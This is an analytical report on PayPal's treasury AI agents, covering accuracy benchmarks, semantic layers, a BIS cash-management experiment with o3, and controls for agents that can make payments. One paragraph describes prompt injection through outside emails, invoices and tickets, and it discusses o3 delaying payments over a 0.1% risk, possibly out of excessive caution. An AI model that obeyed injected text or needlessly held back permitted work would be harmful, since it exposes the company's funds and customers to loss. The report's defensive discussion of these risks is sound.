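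"Cash" is as ambiguous here as in PayPal's own accounts. Suppose the 120 million reais of assets consist of 50 million of the company's own money in the bank, 30 million of customers' money and 40 million on its way from card networks. An employee planning to pay a supplier needs the 50 million figure, because the company can't spend the other 70 million on its bills that day. If the agent answers "120 million" without explanation, the employee could approve a payment that the company can't cover.

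A program can check signs, times and entities without information about why the employee asked, but it can't reliably determine which date or kind of cash the employee meant. It therefore has to request clarification or state its assumption. Stating the assumption is quicker, but it works only if employees read the assumption as well as the number.

Comparing each answer with the previous day's would catch a sudden jump from 5 million to 45 million when nobody had made a trade. But if the sign error has been in the approved definition from the start, the comparison would miss it because the previous day's answer was also 45 million. To catch the error, the treasury would need a separate calculation that doesn't use the same definition, such as an exposure report from the treasury management system.

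It is better to find such errors before staff rely on the agent. Google Cloud suggests collecting 20 to 50 realistic questions and asking each one several times, because a language model may interpret the same words differently each time. The developers then work out whether each failure came from the definitions or the agent's instructions, fix it and run the whole set again. For a treasury, the slow part would be working out the right answers by hand, since answers copied from an existing dashboard could contain the same mistake.

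## How accurate such agents are in tests

No error rate for PayPal's treasury agent seems to be public. The case study's figure of more than 99% refers to the treasury's cash positioning, not to the agent. The closest available evidence is a claim about PayPal's company-wide data agent and a growing number of tests on other companies' data.

### The "near 100%" claim

Google Cloud says the company-wide agent has "near 100% accuracy", but doesn't say how many questions the agent answered, who wrote them or who marked the answers. It doesn't define accuracy beyond quoting Venkata Sangaraju, a senior software engineer at PayPal, who puts it at almost 100% "against our defined metrics".

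"Near-100% accuracy" could mean that once the language model has picked an approved metric, the number returned matches the metric's definition. This would be true almost automatically, because Looker calculates the number from the definition. The phrase could also mean that employees asked questions in their own words and nearly always got the figure they needed. That would be much more impressive, because the agent would have to choose the right metric, date and entity, but nothing in the customer story supports this reading. Google Cloud also advertises "near-100% accuracy" for agents built on its data products in general, so the phrase may be more a sales line than a measurement.

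Like PayPal and Google, OpenAI published no benchmark for its agent. Kerner (2026) reported in *OpenAI's new data agent skips a benchmark* that OpenAI launched the data agent in September 2026 without one, the same week that its rival Databricks released a benchmark.

### Public benchmarks and their answer keys

Researchers usually test these systems by giving each one a question and a database and running the SQL query it writes. The answer counts as correct if the query returns the same data as a reference query written by a person. The score is the share of correct answers.

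Spider 2.0 is one of the hardest of these benchmarks. XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* reports that its databases come from real applications and often have more than 1,000 columns, and that a correct solution can run to over 100 lines of SQL. When the benchmark came out in 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview solved 17.1% of the tasks. By May 2026, the best system had reached 96.70% on Spider 2.0-Snow, a version with 547 questions, according to a leaderboard snapshot in *A Cost-Aware Agentic Architecture for NL-to-SQL over Nested Enterprise Schemas* (2026).

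Scores are lower on BIRD, an older benchmark with 12,751 questions and 95 databases. Google's Gemini-SQL2 scored 80.04% in June 2026, ahead of about 72.8% for GPT-5.5 and 70.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*. The benchmark's site, BIRD-bench, lists 92.96% for a group of data engineers and database students.

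Oddly, the best score is much higher on the harder benchmark. This may be partly because both answer keys have contained many mistakes. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, had SQL experts check examples from both benchmarks with the help of an AI reviewer. They found errors in 52.8% of the examples in BIRD Mini-Dev, a 498-question subset, and in 62.8% of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow examples whose reference queries were public. One reference query swapped latitude and longitude. Another included kindergarten when the question was about grades 1 to 12. Other questions were ambiguous. Earlier researchers had found errors in 49% of BIRD's financial examples.

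A system can therefore lose marks for a correct answer, or gain them by repeating a mistake in the answer key. Jin and colleagues corrected a sample of 100 BIRD questions and retested 16 systems. One, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first. The Spider team updated its reference queries in October 2025, after the audit, and this may have raised later scores. XLANG Lab has also published reference answers so that developers can test their own systems, which makes it easier to tune a system to the benchmark.

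High scores also don't carry over reliably to other companies' data. *A Cost-Aware Agentic Architecture* introduces a benchmark called DevRev, whose table cells contain nested records. Three systems that score between 63% and 73% on Spider 2.0-Snow score only 27% to 37% on DevRev. The paper also presents a competing system, so its choice of test may not be neutral, but that choice alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

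According to *Agentic-SQL Revisited* (2026), the main problem for agents in BIRD is connecting the question to the right data in a large database, while in Spider 2.0 it is keeping a long series of steps on track and handling different versions of SQL. A treasury's questions are probably more like BIRD's, because adding up balances needs only short queries once someone has decided which balances to add.

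Most of these benchmarks also use complete, single questions, while people using a conversational agent leave out details and then ask follow-ups. *BIRD-INTERACT* has 600 tasks of this kind, of which GPT-5 completed 8.67% in one setting and 17.00% in another. Models newer than GPT-5, which dates from 2025, may do far better, but the gap between these results and ordinary BIRD scores is a reason not to use BIRD scores to judge how well an agent handles conversation.

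### How much approved definitions help

The BIRD paper also compared scores with and without one-sentence hints about the data, which supplied information that wasn't in the database. People scored 72.37% without the hints and 92.96% with them. GPT-4, a much older model, gained almost as much, rising from 34.88% to 54.89%.

A semantic layer supplies this kind of information, and several tests in 2026 tried to measure its effect. In *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026) gave three models 99 usable questions about a sample retail database. Each model answered once with only the table structure and once with the addition of a short document explaining the company's measures and conventions. The document raised scores from around 48% to around 68% and made far more difference than the choice of model. Both authors work for Cube, which sells semantic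 layers, though they have published their questions and results.

The database recorded stock levels every day, and models without the document often added the daily levels together, which made the total about 1,000 times too high. The same error could just as easily happen with daily bank balances.

In *GROUND*, Pillai (2026) went further and tested software that enforces the definitions. Pillai, who works for Cox Automotive, wrote 100 questions about an invented car business, 82 of which needed a query. With only the table structure, Claude Opus 4.8 produced SQL that ran 95% of the time but never gave the right figures. This was a harsh test because the correct answers depended on rules the model couldn't have known, such as counting only closed repair orders. With the definitions, it got 50% right. Pillai's full system also gave the model each user's access rules, checked every query before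 running it and sent faulty ones back for correction, which raised the score to 95%.

The system and the marking used the same checks, which favours the system. Pillai therefore repeated the test on 40 questions about real US vehicle-safety data, with reference queries he wrote by hand. The full system answered all 40 correctly and averaged 97% in three further runs.

Semantic layers did less well in the most recent test. In *Analytics Agent Bench*, Sikaria (2026) reports that his team put 107 real business questions to an analytics agent in more than 150 runs. The agent scored 32% when it had only table definitions. With documentation and semantic views written by hand, it scored at most 44%, although these had taken about 160 hours to build. The score rose to 83% when the team extracted metric definitions from queries its analysts had already run and checked them against the database.

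| Test | Questions | Table structure only | With definitions | With definitions and enforced checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rumiantsau and Fokeev | 99 | 46–51% | 68–69% | not tested |
| Pillai, invented data | 82 | 0% | 50% | 95% |
| Pillai, vehicle-safety data | 40 | 65% | 68% | 100% |
| Sikaria | 107 | 32% | up to 44% if written by hand, 83% if taken from past queries | not reported |

So grounding an agent in a semantic layer can improve its accuracy modestly or by a very large amount. In the vehicle-safety test, definitions alone added only three points, mainly because the model still included data the user had no right to see. Looker is closer to Pillai's full system than to a document in a prompt, since it writes the SQL itself and applies the user's permissions. A test by dbt Labs, another seller of semantic layers, may be the better comparison for PayPal. Rumiantsau and Fokeev report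 that in this test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 98.2% accuracy and GPT-5.3-Codex reached 100% when they used a well-prepared semantic layer. Without the layer, they scored 90.0% and 84.1% on the same prepared data.

"Near 100%" is therefore believable for questions that the definitions cover, but much less so for the rest. Pillai also wrote 40 deliberately awkward questions, many about metrics that sounded normal but had no approved definition. Opus 4.8 got 86% of the figures right. When asked about "year-over-year change", it invented a formula in all three runs instead of saying that none existed. Ordinary code enforced the checks on permissions and required filters, so they held every time, even with a much weaker model. The model still had to judge for itself whether a question had an approved answer.

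Better models may not remove this problem. Coginiti's *Better Models Make Semantic Context Matter More* (2026) summarises a paper from Berkeley and Stanford in which over 60% of the remaining failures came from the meaning of the data or the agent's environment. Coginiti sells software for managing data definitions, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but Sikaria's team found the same pattern. An open-weight model that started 8 points behind finished ahead once it had the past queries.

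### An experiment with cash decisions

None of these tests used a corporate treasury's data. Finance benchmarks tend to cover other work. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), for example, tests how well agents allocate a company's resources as conditions change. The experiment closest to a treasurer's daily work is in *AI agents for cash management in payment systems* (Aldasoro and Desai, 2025), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks.

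Aldasoro and Desai asked OpenAI's o3 model to act as a cash manager at a bank, deciding which payments to send and which to hold. A bank that sends everything at once may have nothing left for an urgent payment, and one that waits too long annoys its customers or pays for the delay. The model got a short description of each situation and had to give a brief answer, without access to a bank's systems. The researchers ran each of three scenarios ten times, in a new session each time.

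In the simplest test, the bank has $10 and two $1 payments waiting, and an urgent $10 payment may come up in the next period. The model held back both small payments in all ten runs. It did the same when the researchers replaced the word "urgent" with similar terms or raised the amounts to billions, and in seven out of ten runs when the chance of the urgent payment was only 0.1%. The researchers interpret this as a clear precautionary motive, but it could equally be excessive caution, because a bank that delayed payments over every one-in-a-thousand risk would delay a great many. The prompt didn't say what a delay cost, so there is no correct answer to compare the model's choices with.

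The second scenario has a $1 payment and a $2 payment waiting, a 90% chance that $2 will come in, and a 50% chance of an urgent $10 payment in the next period. In nine of ten runs, the model sent only the $1 payment. Aldasoro and Desai acknowledge that this isn't fully optimal, which seems too mild a criticism. The bank could have sent the $2 payment and still had its $10 if the $2 arrived, and it would fall short of $10 whichever payment it sent if the money didn't arrive. The model took the same risk of a shortfall to pay half as much, and the only benefit was that any shortfall would be $1 smaller.

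In the third scenario, the model must decide how much money a bank should set aside at the start of the day, which costs 1.5% of the amount. The bank has to pay $5 in the first period and has a 90% chance of having to make an urgent $10 payment in the second. It also has a 99% chance of receiving $5 in each period. The model set aside $5 in eight of ten runs and more in the other two. Setting aside $5 is sensible because another $5 would cost 7.5 cents and prevent an expected loss of about half a cent if borrowing costs 3%.

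The reasoning behind it was less sound. The published summary of the model's reasoning puts the chance of having to borrow at 0.00045, or 0.045%, if both incoming payments fail. But the bank comes up short if either of them fails:

0.90 × (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 0.018

That is 1.8%, about 40 times the model's figure of 0.045%. The error made no difference here because a shortfall cost so little. If a shortfall had cost more, a treasurer who relied on the model's figure could have set aside far too little.

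In another test, ChatGPT's agent mode filled in a multiple-choice form about similar situations. It tended to ask for human help when a question described suspicious instructions, such as several $50 million transfers from a client who normally sent $1 million to $5 million. Aldasoro and Desai describe its answers as generally quick and logically consistent.

The experiment shows that a general-purpose model can give reasonable advice on small, tidy problems. But a model can repeat a wrong answer consistently, and real cash managers have incomplete data and many more payments. o3 is now an old model, although GPT-5 gave consistent results in key scenarios. Aldasoro and Desai have become more cautious in their claims. In the working paper's abstract, they wrote that the agent "closely replicates" prudent practice and that routine tasks could be automated. In the later journal version, they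 call its recommendations "broadly consistent" with such practice and write that models "may assist" with routine decisions.

The policy brief *From prompts to payments*, by Aldasoro and Desai, recommends starting with low-risk work, such as queues of non-urgent payments, and keeping people in charge. It also calls for simulations with many agents before any system-wide use, because a bank that delays a payment leaves another bank without incoming funds. Desai has since co-written a conference paper on that subject, *Strategic Interactions of AI Agents in Payment Systems* (Danisman, Desai and colleagues, 2026).

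As far as outsiders can tell, PayPal's conversational agent has an easier task because it looks up figures and leaves decisions to people.

### What an error rate means in practice

Suppose an agent gets 95% of its answers right, like Pillai's full system on invented data, and a treasury analyst uses it to fill in a report with 20 figures. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole report is right is:

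0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

If an agent gets each figure right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, a report with 20 figures would have about a 36% chance of being fully correct. That chance rises to 82% at 99% accuracy and 98% at 99.9%. An accuracy that is high for a single answer can therefore be poor for a whole report, particularly when nothing marks the wrong figure.

The errors probably wouldn't be independent, because one faulty definition makes every figure that uses it wrong. The chance of a fully correct report would therefore be higher than the 36% expected with independent errors, but reports with errors would contain more of them on average.

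A treasury agent may well do better than the benchmarks suggest, because the benchmarks use unfamiliar databases and new questions. PayPal's treasury has spent years reconciling its data, and its staff presumably ask many of the same questions every morning. Once someone has checked the query for the daily cash position, the agent can reuse it, and corrected errors should not recur. Such a narrow tool could plausibly answer well over 99% of its standard questions correctly.

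Existing dashboards can answer standard questions. The agent is most useful for new questions, which have no checked query to reuse. PayPal's agent could therefore be almost perfect on most days but unreliable in the week when a bank is in trouble and everyone is asking unusual questions. A single accuracy figure would not show this difference, so a useful test would report accuracy separately for standard and new questions.

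### A test PayPal could run

PayPal could test its agent against balances it already knows. It would pick a date for which it has closed its books, such as 30 June 2026, and make a fixed copy of the treasury's data for that day. Staff who had not written the agent's definitions would then use bank statements and accounting records to work out the answers to a set of questions. Daily AI in Testing Briefing's *Testing Conversational Data Agents with Semantic Contract Gating* (2026) recommends the same basic method of calculating answers in advance, and adds questions with ambiguous dates to see whether the agent applies the official definition or asks what the user means.

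The 20 to 50 test questions that Google Cloud suggests are enough to find obvious faults, but not to establish an accuracy near 100%. An agent that answers 50 questions without a mistake could still have a true error rate of almost 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 different questions answered without a mistake. Asking the same question ten times helps find inconsistency, but doesn't count as ten of those 300.

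About half of the questions could be routine and the rest new. Some should have no answer in the data, and some should have several. For example, "How much customer money did we have?" has three defensible answers for that date. The agent should pass that question only if it asks which answer the employee wants or states which one it used. The testers could also delete one subsidiary's balances from the copy and check whether the agent warns that its total is incomplete.

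PayPal should count wrong answers separately from refusals and requests for clarification. In the dbt Labs test, failures with a semantic layer were typically refusals, while failures without one were wrong answers stated with confidence. A refusal takes up a few minutes of an analyst's time, but a wrong number could lead to an unnecessary currency trade. PayPal should also record the size of each error in dollars and give its analysts some of the same questions, since they make mistakes too.

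Working out 300 answers by hand would take 100 hours if each took 20 minutes. That is about 6% of the time PayPal says it saves each year on cash positioning.

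## PayPal's other assistants and the step from answering to acting

The conversational agent is one of several AI tools in PayPal's treasury, many of which came from the 2025 request for staff to name their most cumbersome processes. Kammy Tsang, the head of global cash management, told Buchholz that the team is proudest of helping to create these tools, because doing so raised morale and let colleagues directly shape their department's future.

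The rest of PayPal was also adopting AI. The company held its first AI summit for employees in July 2025 (Das, *PayPal's AI Summit 2025*, 2025). In October it announced that every employee would get the business version of ChatGPT (Storyboard18, *PayPal partners with OpenAI to bring in-chat shopping to ChatGPT by 2026*, 2025).

Asking staff is a good way to find tedious work, but the most tedious work isn't always the most important. People are more likely to complain about a form they fill in every day than about a yearly review of bank limits, though a mistake in the review could cost far more. Staff also can't report errors they haven't noticed.

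### Three agents or eleven assistants

Balcioglu distinguishes everyday assistants from agents that can instruct other systems. Use of the assistants spread without a central plan, and the treasury now runs workshops where people share what works. An agent can send a bad instruction straight to another system, whereas an assistant's bad summary does harm only if someone relies on it.

Buchholz names three agents. Balcioglu presents them all as AI that can instruct other systems, but only one of the descriptions includes any action beyond analysis.

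| Agent | Status on 1 July 2026 | Described use | Described as acting in other systems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational agent | Operational | Answers questions about treasury data and builds dashboards | No |
| Counterparty agent | Nearly completed | Assesses and monitors banks and other institutions | No |
| Account agent | In design | Coordinates the opening and closing of bank accounts | Yes |

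A week later, EuroFinance's *Meet the shortlist* (2026), which presents the candidates for its treasury awards, credited PayPal with "eleven production AI assistants" that automate tasks which used to take hours. "Production" means that staff use them for real work. Only one of Buchholz's three agents had reached that stage, so at least ten of the eleven must be assistants other than those three, unless the counterparty agent went live that week.

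Neither source explains why the two counts differ. The simplest explanation is that the eleven include everyday assistants, perhaps ones employees set up for their own tasks, while Buchholz describes only the more ambitious projects. PayPal could also have counted parts of one agent separately. EuroFinance doesn't list the eleven, and its short description presumably comes from PayPal's award entry, so the number is best treated as PayPal's own count.

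There seems to be no later public news about the counterparty agent or the account agent. The summary of the November story in PYMNTS mentions only the conversational agent. The counterparty agent may well have gone live since July without an announcement, because companies rarely publicise internal software.

### The counterparty agent

A counterparty is a bank or other institution that holds a company's money or is on the other side of its contracts. If the counterparty fails, the company may lose money or wait months to get it back. PayPal's agent is meant to assess how creditworthy each counterparty is, monitor changes in its risk, and show where PayPal has too much money with one institution. Deutsche Bank, which published the case study, is presumably one of the institutions the agent will assess.

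Creditworthiness is how likely an institution is to pay what it owes. Treasuries usually judge it from credit ratings, published accounts and market prices, such as the interest rate investors demand for lending to a bank. Ratings are easy to use but change slowly. Silicon Valley Bank still had investment-grade ratings two days before it failed in March 2023. Market prices react faster, but they also move for reasons unrelated to a bank's ability to pay.

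A language model could help by reading far more news and financial reports than a treasury analyst has time for. ServiceNow, a software company, already uses AI to compare market news with its investments and send alerts, according to the Association for Financial Professionals' *Pinnacle Award Finalists* (2026). The difficult part is deciding which news deserves an alert, because people will stop reading alerts if the agent sends 50 a day.

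Concentration is easier to calculate. Suppose a company has $13.5 billion of corporate cash, the same amount as PayPal, and keeps $2 billion of it at one bank. The bank's share is:

2 ÷ 13.5 = 14.8%

If the company's policy allows no more than 10% at any bank, the limit is $1.35 billion and the company is $650 million over it. The deposit and the limit are both invented, because PayPal doesn't publish either.

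The result depends heavily on what the company counts. Only about $7.0 billion of PayPal's $13.5 billion was cash or cash equivalents in March, and $2 billion is about 29% of the $7.0 billion. If the same bank also held $3 billion of customer funds, it would have $5 billion of the combined $53 billion, or 9.4%, which is within the limit. An agent that used the combined total would report no problem, even though the company had put nearly 15% of its own money in one bank.

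A deposit can also exceed the limit without growing. PayPal's corporate cash fell from $14.75 billion in December to $13.47 billion in March, so a deposit of $1.4 billion would have been 9.5% of the total in December and 10.4% in March. Spending only the excess would still leave the deposit over the limit, because spending also reduces the total. If the company in the example spent $650 million from its $2 billion deposit, the bank would still have 10.5% of what was left. To get back to the limit, the company would have to spend about $722 million or move $650 million to other banks.

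The company's exposure to the bank may extend beyond the deposit. If the investment portfolio also contains $200 million of the bank's bonds, the share rises from 14.8% to 16.3%. Bonds are often issued by a different legal entity in the same banking group, so the agent needs a reliable list of each group's entities. Hedges also add to the exposure when the bank owes the company money on them. PayPal's move of its currency contracts into the main treasury system should make these hedges easier to include.

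Stablecoins add counterparties, such as the issuer and the banks that hold its reserves. Tsang says PayPal assesses counterparty, operational and liquidity risk before using stablecoins, EuroFinance reports. It isn't clear whether the new agent will cover them.

As described, the agent lets people decide whether to move money. That limit is sensible, partly because a struggling bank can fail faster if many depositors withdraw their money at once. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, has warned of such herd behaviour among similar treasury agents, according to PYMNTS's *What Happens When 10,000 Treasury Agents Make the Same Decision?* (2026).

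### The account agent

Opening a corporate bank account can take weeks and involve several departments, so it is a natural complaint in a survey of cumbersome work. PayPal has about 1,000 accounts and needs more when it launches products. According to an undated PayPal job advert, a treasury manager in Luxembourg works with a "Bank Admin team" to set up accounts and funding sweeps, which are automatic transfers between accounts.

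The treasury's cash management and technology teams are building the account agent together. Buchholz says it will coordinate an account's full life cycle across PayPal's internal ticketing and messaging systems, and that whoever requested the account will be able to follow progress in real time. She doesn't describe the individual steps, but a typical request would probably go as follows.

An employee asks for an account and gives the legal entity, country, currency and purpose. The agent creates a ticket, which is a record of the request and its status, and asks for anything missing. It could also search the existing accounts in case PayPal already has a suitable one. It then messages the people who must approve the request, such as treasury, legal and compliance staff, and reminds them if they don't reply.

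Next, someone has to send the bank its completed forms, company documents and a list of people authorised to sign. The bank makes its own checks, which PayPal's software can do little to speed up. Once the account is open, the treasury has to add it to its system of record, connect the bank's statements and decide who may make payments from it. The agent can then notify the requester and close the ticket. If it closes the ticket before the treasury connects the statements, PayPal will have a new account whose balance the conversational agent can't include in its answers.

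Closing an account is risky because customers, card networks or tax authorities may still be sending money to it, and regular payments may still leave from it. A careful process redirects those payments, waits for outstanding ones to settle, moves the remaining balance and gets the bank's written confirmation. An agent that checked only for a zero balance could close an account the day before a large payment was due to arrive.

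The agent may be able to do less than its name suggests. Buchholz mentions internal ticketing and messaging systems, but no connection to a bank. If the agent uses only those internal systems, it will follow up on approvals and update records while people continue to deal with the bank. That would still be useful, because much of the delay in such work comes from waiting for someone to notice a message. Its mistakes would usually be misdirected requests rather than lost payments.

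### When a mistake takes effect

The difference between an agent that answers and one that acts is clearest when both use the same bad data. In the counterparty example, the company had $2 billion at one bank and needed to move $650 million. If an employee moved $700 million at 8 a.m., leaving $1.3 billion, an agent that still had the previous evening's balance would show $2 billion.

If the agent can only answer questions, it will report that the bank holds 14.8% of the company's cash, and the employee who made the transfer can see the figure is out of date. If the agent can make payments, it may move another $650 million and leave $650 million in the account. If $900 million of payments are due that afternoon, the account will be $250 million short. The company can bring its own money back from another bank, but perhaps too late for those payments. Money sent to someone outside the company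 might not come back at all.

The most basic protection is to separate permission to read from permission to write. If an agent has read-only access, the database rejects any attempt to change a record, whatever the language model produces. This is much safer than giving the model write access and telling it in the prompt not to use it. Write permissions can also be narrow. An agent might be allowed to create a ticket but not approve it, or prepare a payment but not release it.

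Companies already divide payments this way between employees. One enters the payment and another approves it, so neither can send money alone. Accountants call this separation of duties. An agent that can do both jobs removes this protection, even if the payment system records two different user names. Having a second agent approve payments helps less if both agents use the same language model, because they may misread the same document in the same way.

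Human approval is more independent, but it takes time. PayPal sends about 3,000 wires a month, or roughly 143 every working day. If an agent prepared them all and one person spent two minutes checking each, the checks would take nearly five hours a day. The person would probably start approving routine payments without reading them. A company can avoid this by requiring approval only above a certain amount, but then it also needs a daily limit. Otherwise an agent could send ten payments of $900,000 under a $1 million threshold. The approver should also see the amount and recipient as the payment system recorded them, because the agent's summary could contain the same error as the payment.

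Logs make it possible to work out what went wrong. A useful log would include the request, the data the agent retrieved, the instruction it sent, the person who approved it and the model version. The version matters because the same request can produce a different action after a supplier updates its model. Logs don't stop a bad payment, though, and a model's explanation of its actions can't replace a record of them.

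Someone could also manipulate what the agent reads. Emails, invoices and tickets can come from outside the treasury, and a language model may treat text in them as instructions. People fall for forged invoices too, so treasuries already have some suitable defences, such as confirming new bank details by phoning a number they have on file. Denying payment rights to any agent that reads outside documents also helps. In Aldasoro and Desai's test, ChatGPT's agent mode tended to ask for human help with suspicious instructions, but this behaviour is not reliable enough to serve as a control.

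PayPal has described a few of these protections for its company-wide data agent, including encrypted credentials and a layer that monitors and records requests. Buchholz mentions no permissions, approvals or logs for any of the treasury's agents. PayPal may still have them, since a bank's article about a client is unlikely to list security controls, but without those details outsiders can't judge whether the account agent would be safe to use.

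Agents at other companies have already started to act, including some at Delivery Hero, which is also on EuroFinance's shortlist. Google's investment agents can place trades, but AFP reports that the company piloted them with a treasury manager's approval. PYMNTS's *Why CFOs Are Letting AI Agents Touch Their Cash* describes the general approach as "bounded autonomy", with strict policies, low-risk investments, audit trails and thresholds above which a person must decide. PayPal's public plans are more cautious, since they don't describe any of its three agents as moving money.

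### Rules that apply whoever does the work

A treasury can't transfer its legal duties to software. If an agent invests customer funds in the wrong asset, PayPal is as responsible as it would be if an employee had done it.

In the United States, state money transmission laws govern much of what PayPal may do with customer funds. PayPal's subsidiary PayPal, Inc. holds licences in the District of Columbia and every state that requires one, according to TipRanks, an investment site that republishes PayPal's risk disclosures. The state laws generally require a licensed company to hold "permissible investments" worth at least as much as it owes its customers. Cash, bank deposits and US government securities usually qualify, though details vary by state. *Fair Value Measurement of Assets and Liabilities*, an undated table from PayPal's accounts on edgar.tools, lists $3.5 billion of US government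 and agency securities in the customer pool.

The type of investment therefore matters as well as the total. Suppose a licensed company owes customers $10 billion and has $10.2 billion of permissible investments. An agent looking for a better return moves $500 million into a fund that doesn't qualify. The company still has $10.2 billion of assets, but only $9.7 billion count, so it is $300 million short of the legal requirement. A program that checked only the total would miss the shortfall, so it would be better to check each investment against the list of permissible ones before the trade.

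Luxembourg is different because PayPal's main European subsidiary is a bank there. Payment companies without a banking licence generally have to keep customers' money separate from their own. A bank may lend some of it out, but it has to meet capital and liquidity rules, including holding enough liquid assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. If PayPal had set aside $2 billion of European customers' money for lending, that could explain why the amount it owed customers in June was exactly $2 billion more than the matching assets on its balance sheet. The balance sheet doesn't confirm this.

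EU law also limits how much a bank may have at risk with any one counterparty, normally to 25% of the bank's core capital rather than a share of cash as in the earlier example. A bank with core capital of €2 billion could normally have no more than €500 million with one counterparty, so a €600 million deposit would be too large even if it were a small percentage of the whole group's cash. PayPal's counterparty agent would need to apply this limit to the Luxembourg bank separately. People do at least some of this work today, as the treasury manager's duties in PayPal's Luxembourg job advert include ensuring that enough money is available for "operational and regulatory requirements" and supporting key controls.

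PayPal also has to control how it produces its financial reports. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law from 2002, the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company must certify its reports, and management must assess the controls behind them. PayPal identifies itself in its quarterly filing as a "large accelerated filer", so an outside auditor must examine those controls too.

These rules hardly matter if an employee asks the conversational agent for a balance out of curiosity, but if the figure goes into the quarterly accounts, PayPal needs evidence that the data was complete and the calculation correct, as it would for a spreadsheet. The agent's answers can also vary with the wording of a question or a new version of the model, so a test that it passed in March may not be enough in September. The easiest solution is to use the agent to explore data and to take the figures for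 the accounts from a fixed report.

The Luxembourg bank is also subject to the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), EU rules on technology risk in finance that have applied since January 2025. Banks must test their important systems, report major failures to their regulator and keep a register of contracts with technology suppliers. A supplier can be another company in the same group, so the rules would still apply if the Luxembourg bank depended on an agent run by the treasury in California. The bank would need to know which outside company provides the language model and, if the agent supports an important function, how to continue without it.

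How much of this applies to an agent depends on what PayPal uses it for. A tool that summarises bank reports for an analyst raises few of these questions, while one that moves customer money in Europe could raise nearly all of them.

### What happens to the staff

Balcioglu tells his team that AI multiplies their productivity and is not a threat, and that their experience with it now gives them a professional advantage. He may be right about the value of that experience, but he was speaking during a large reduction in PayPal's workforce.

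In May 2026 PayPal announced plans under its new chief executive, Enrique Lores, to cut about 20% of its jobs over two to three years and save at least $1.5 billion (Smith, 2026, *PayPal Plans Job Cuts as Fintech's New CEO Pursues Turnaround Strategy*). Lores also reorganised the company into three units, for checkout, consumer finance (including Venmo) and payment services (including crypto) (Chiglinsky, 2026, *PayPal CEO Reshapes Businesses, Makes Venmo Standalone Unit*). In November PayPal changed several senior executives as it began a new three-year plan (PYMNTS, 2026, *PayPal Shuffles Executive Ranks to Deliver Three-Year Plan*).

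The cuts became visible in late summer. The Irish Times' *More than 160 jobs at risk at Paypal's Irish arm* (2026) linked the Irish losses to the global plan. Chowdhury's *PayPal layoffs expand* (2026) reported 251 job losses at the San Jose headquarters, where Balcioglu works. Those were mainly in technology and product teams, according to 星島日報's *PayPal全球重組 聖荷西裁員251人* (2026). 金融界's *裁员”成财报季关键词! 从PayPal到沃尔沃，华尔街开始区分AI提效与被动收缩* (2026) reported that PayPal had cut more than 2,000 jobs and over a quarter of its management posts by early November.

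Investors partly attribute the cuts to AI. 金融界 reports that many of them think companies are using it to remove layers of management and handle customer service. An automated summary on the investment site AllInvestView says that PayPal itself linked its cost reductions to AI adoption and simplification, though such summaries are weak evidence of what executives said. The chief executive of Block, another payments company, more explicitly cited AI as a primary factor in its latest layoffs, according to American Banker's *PayPal reports first earnings under new CEO*.

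No public source seems to link AI to any job lost or created in PayPal's treasury. The published time savings are also too small to explain large cuts there. Even Palamuttam's higher estimate of 3,500 hours a year equals about 1.7 full-time jobs, which would be 20% of a department of only eight or nine people. The eleven assistants may have saved more, but EuroFinance gives no total.

The cuts could still affect the treasury's AI projects. Staff made their suggestions in 2025, before Lores announced the savings programme. An employee asked for suggestions now might hesitate to identify the parts of their job that software could do.

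## Treasury agents at other companies in 2026

PayPal was one of five companies shortlisted for EuroFinance's 2026 award for technology and AI, alongside Microsoft, Delivery Hero, ServiceNow and the energy company Naturgy. EuroFinance published the shortlist in July and has presumably picked a winner since, but the winner doesn't seem to be listed on any public page. The shortlist gives a fair idea of what ambitious treasuries do with AI, or at least of what they put in award entries, but it is a poor guide to the average treasury because companies without results to show don't enter.

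The table compares the five companies' tools by the data they use, what they produce, whether they can act in other systems, and what results the companies have published. Delivery Hero has two rows because its chatbot and its newer agents do very different work.

| Tool | Data | Output | Power to act | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PayPal's conversational agent | The treasury's own records | Answers and dashboards | No known power | None for the agent itself |
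| Microsoft's Qiro | Outside news and internal exposures | Warnings and recommendations | Treasurers decide | 8,000 hours a year, expected |
| Delivery Hero's chatbot | Policies, manuals and training material | Answers about procedures | No known power | A score of about 0.9 on an unexplained scale |
| Delivery Hero's agents | Unknown | Liquidity, currency and risk measures | Reportedly trigger actions | Faster queries, without a figure |
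| ServiceNow's data platform | Treasury data from several systems | Cash analysis and forecasts | No known power | Better forecasts, without a figure |
| Naturgy's AI tools | Unknown | Forecasts, help with guarantees and decisions | No known power | None |

None of the five seems to have published an error rate. PayPal hasn't published one for its agent either, which is normal for the industry, but that doesn't make the omission more reassuring.

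### Microsoft's Qiro

While PayPal's staff ask their agent about PayPal's money, Qiro monitors events outside Microsoft and links them to the company's own exposures. An undated summary, Microsoft's *Treasury Intelligence Agent*, explains that the company wanted this because staff were gathering information by hand from scattered sources, which duplicated work and led to inconsistent judgments of risk. Bank failures and geopolitical shocks had also shown that the treasury was reacting too slowly.

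Jayna Bundy, Microsoft's treasurer, described what is very probably the same tool at Sibos, a banking conference, in Frankfurt in 2025. Treasury Today's *Microsoft talks agentic AI use case and optimisation tips* (2026) doesn't name the tool, but reports that Microsoft classifies the likely impact of news in a data lake as low, medium or high risk. Bundy gave the example of currency exposure in Argentina. The tool can recommend ways to reduce the risk, so she doesn't have to start by contacting her whole team to find out how much is at stake.

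In a hypothetical case, a company's assets in Argentine pesos exceed its peso liabilities by the equivalent of $40 million, and a news agency reports that the government may let the peso fall. Before the software can sensibly suggest a hedge, it has to identify the report as relevant, connect it to the subsidiaries that hold pesos, retrieve their net exposure and estimate the loss, which would be $8 million if the peso fell 20%.

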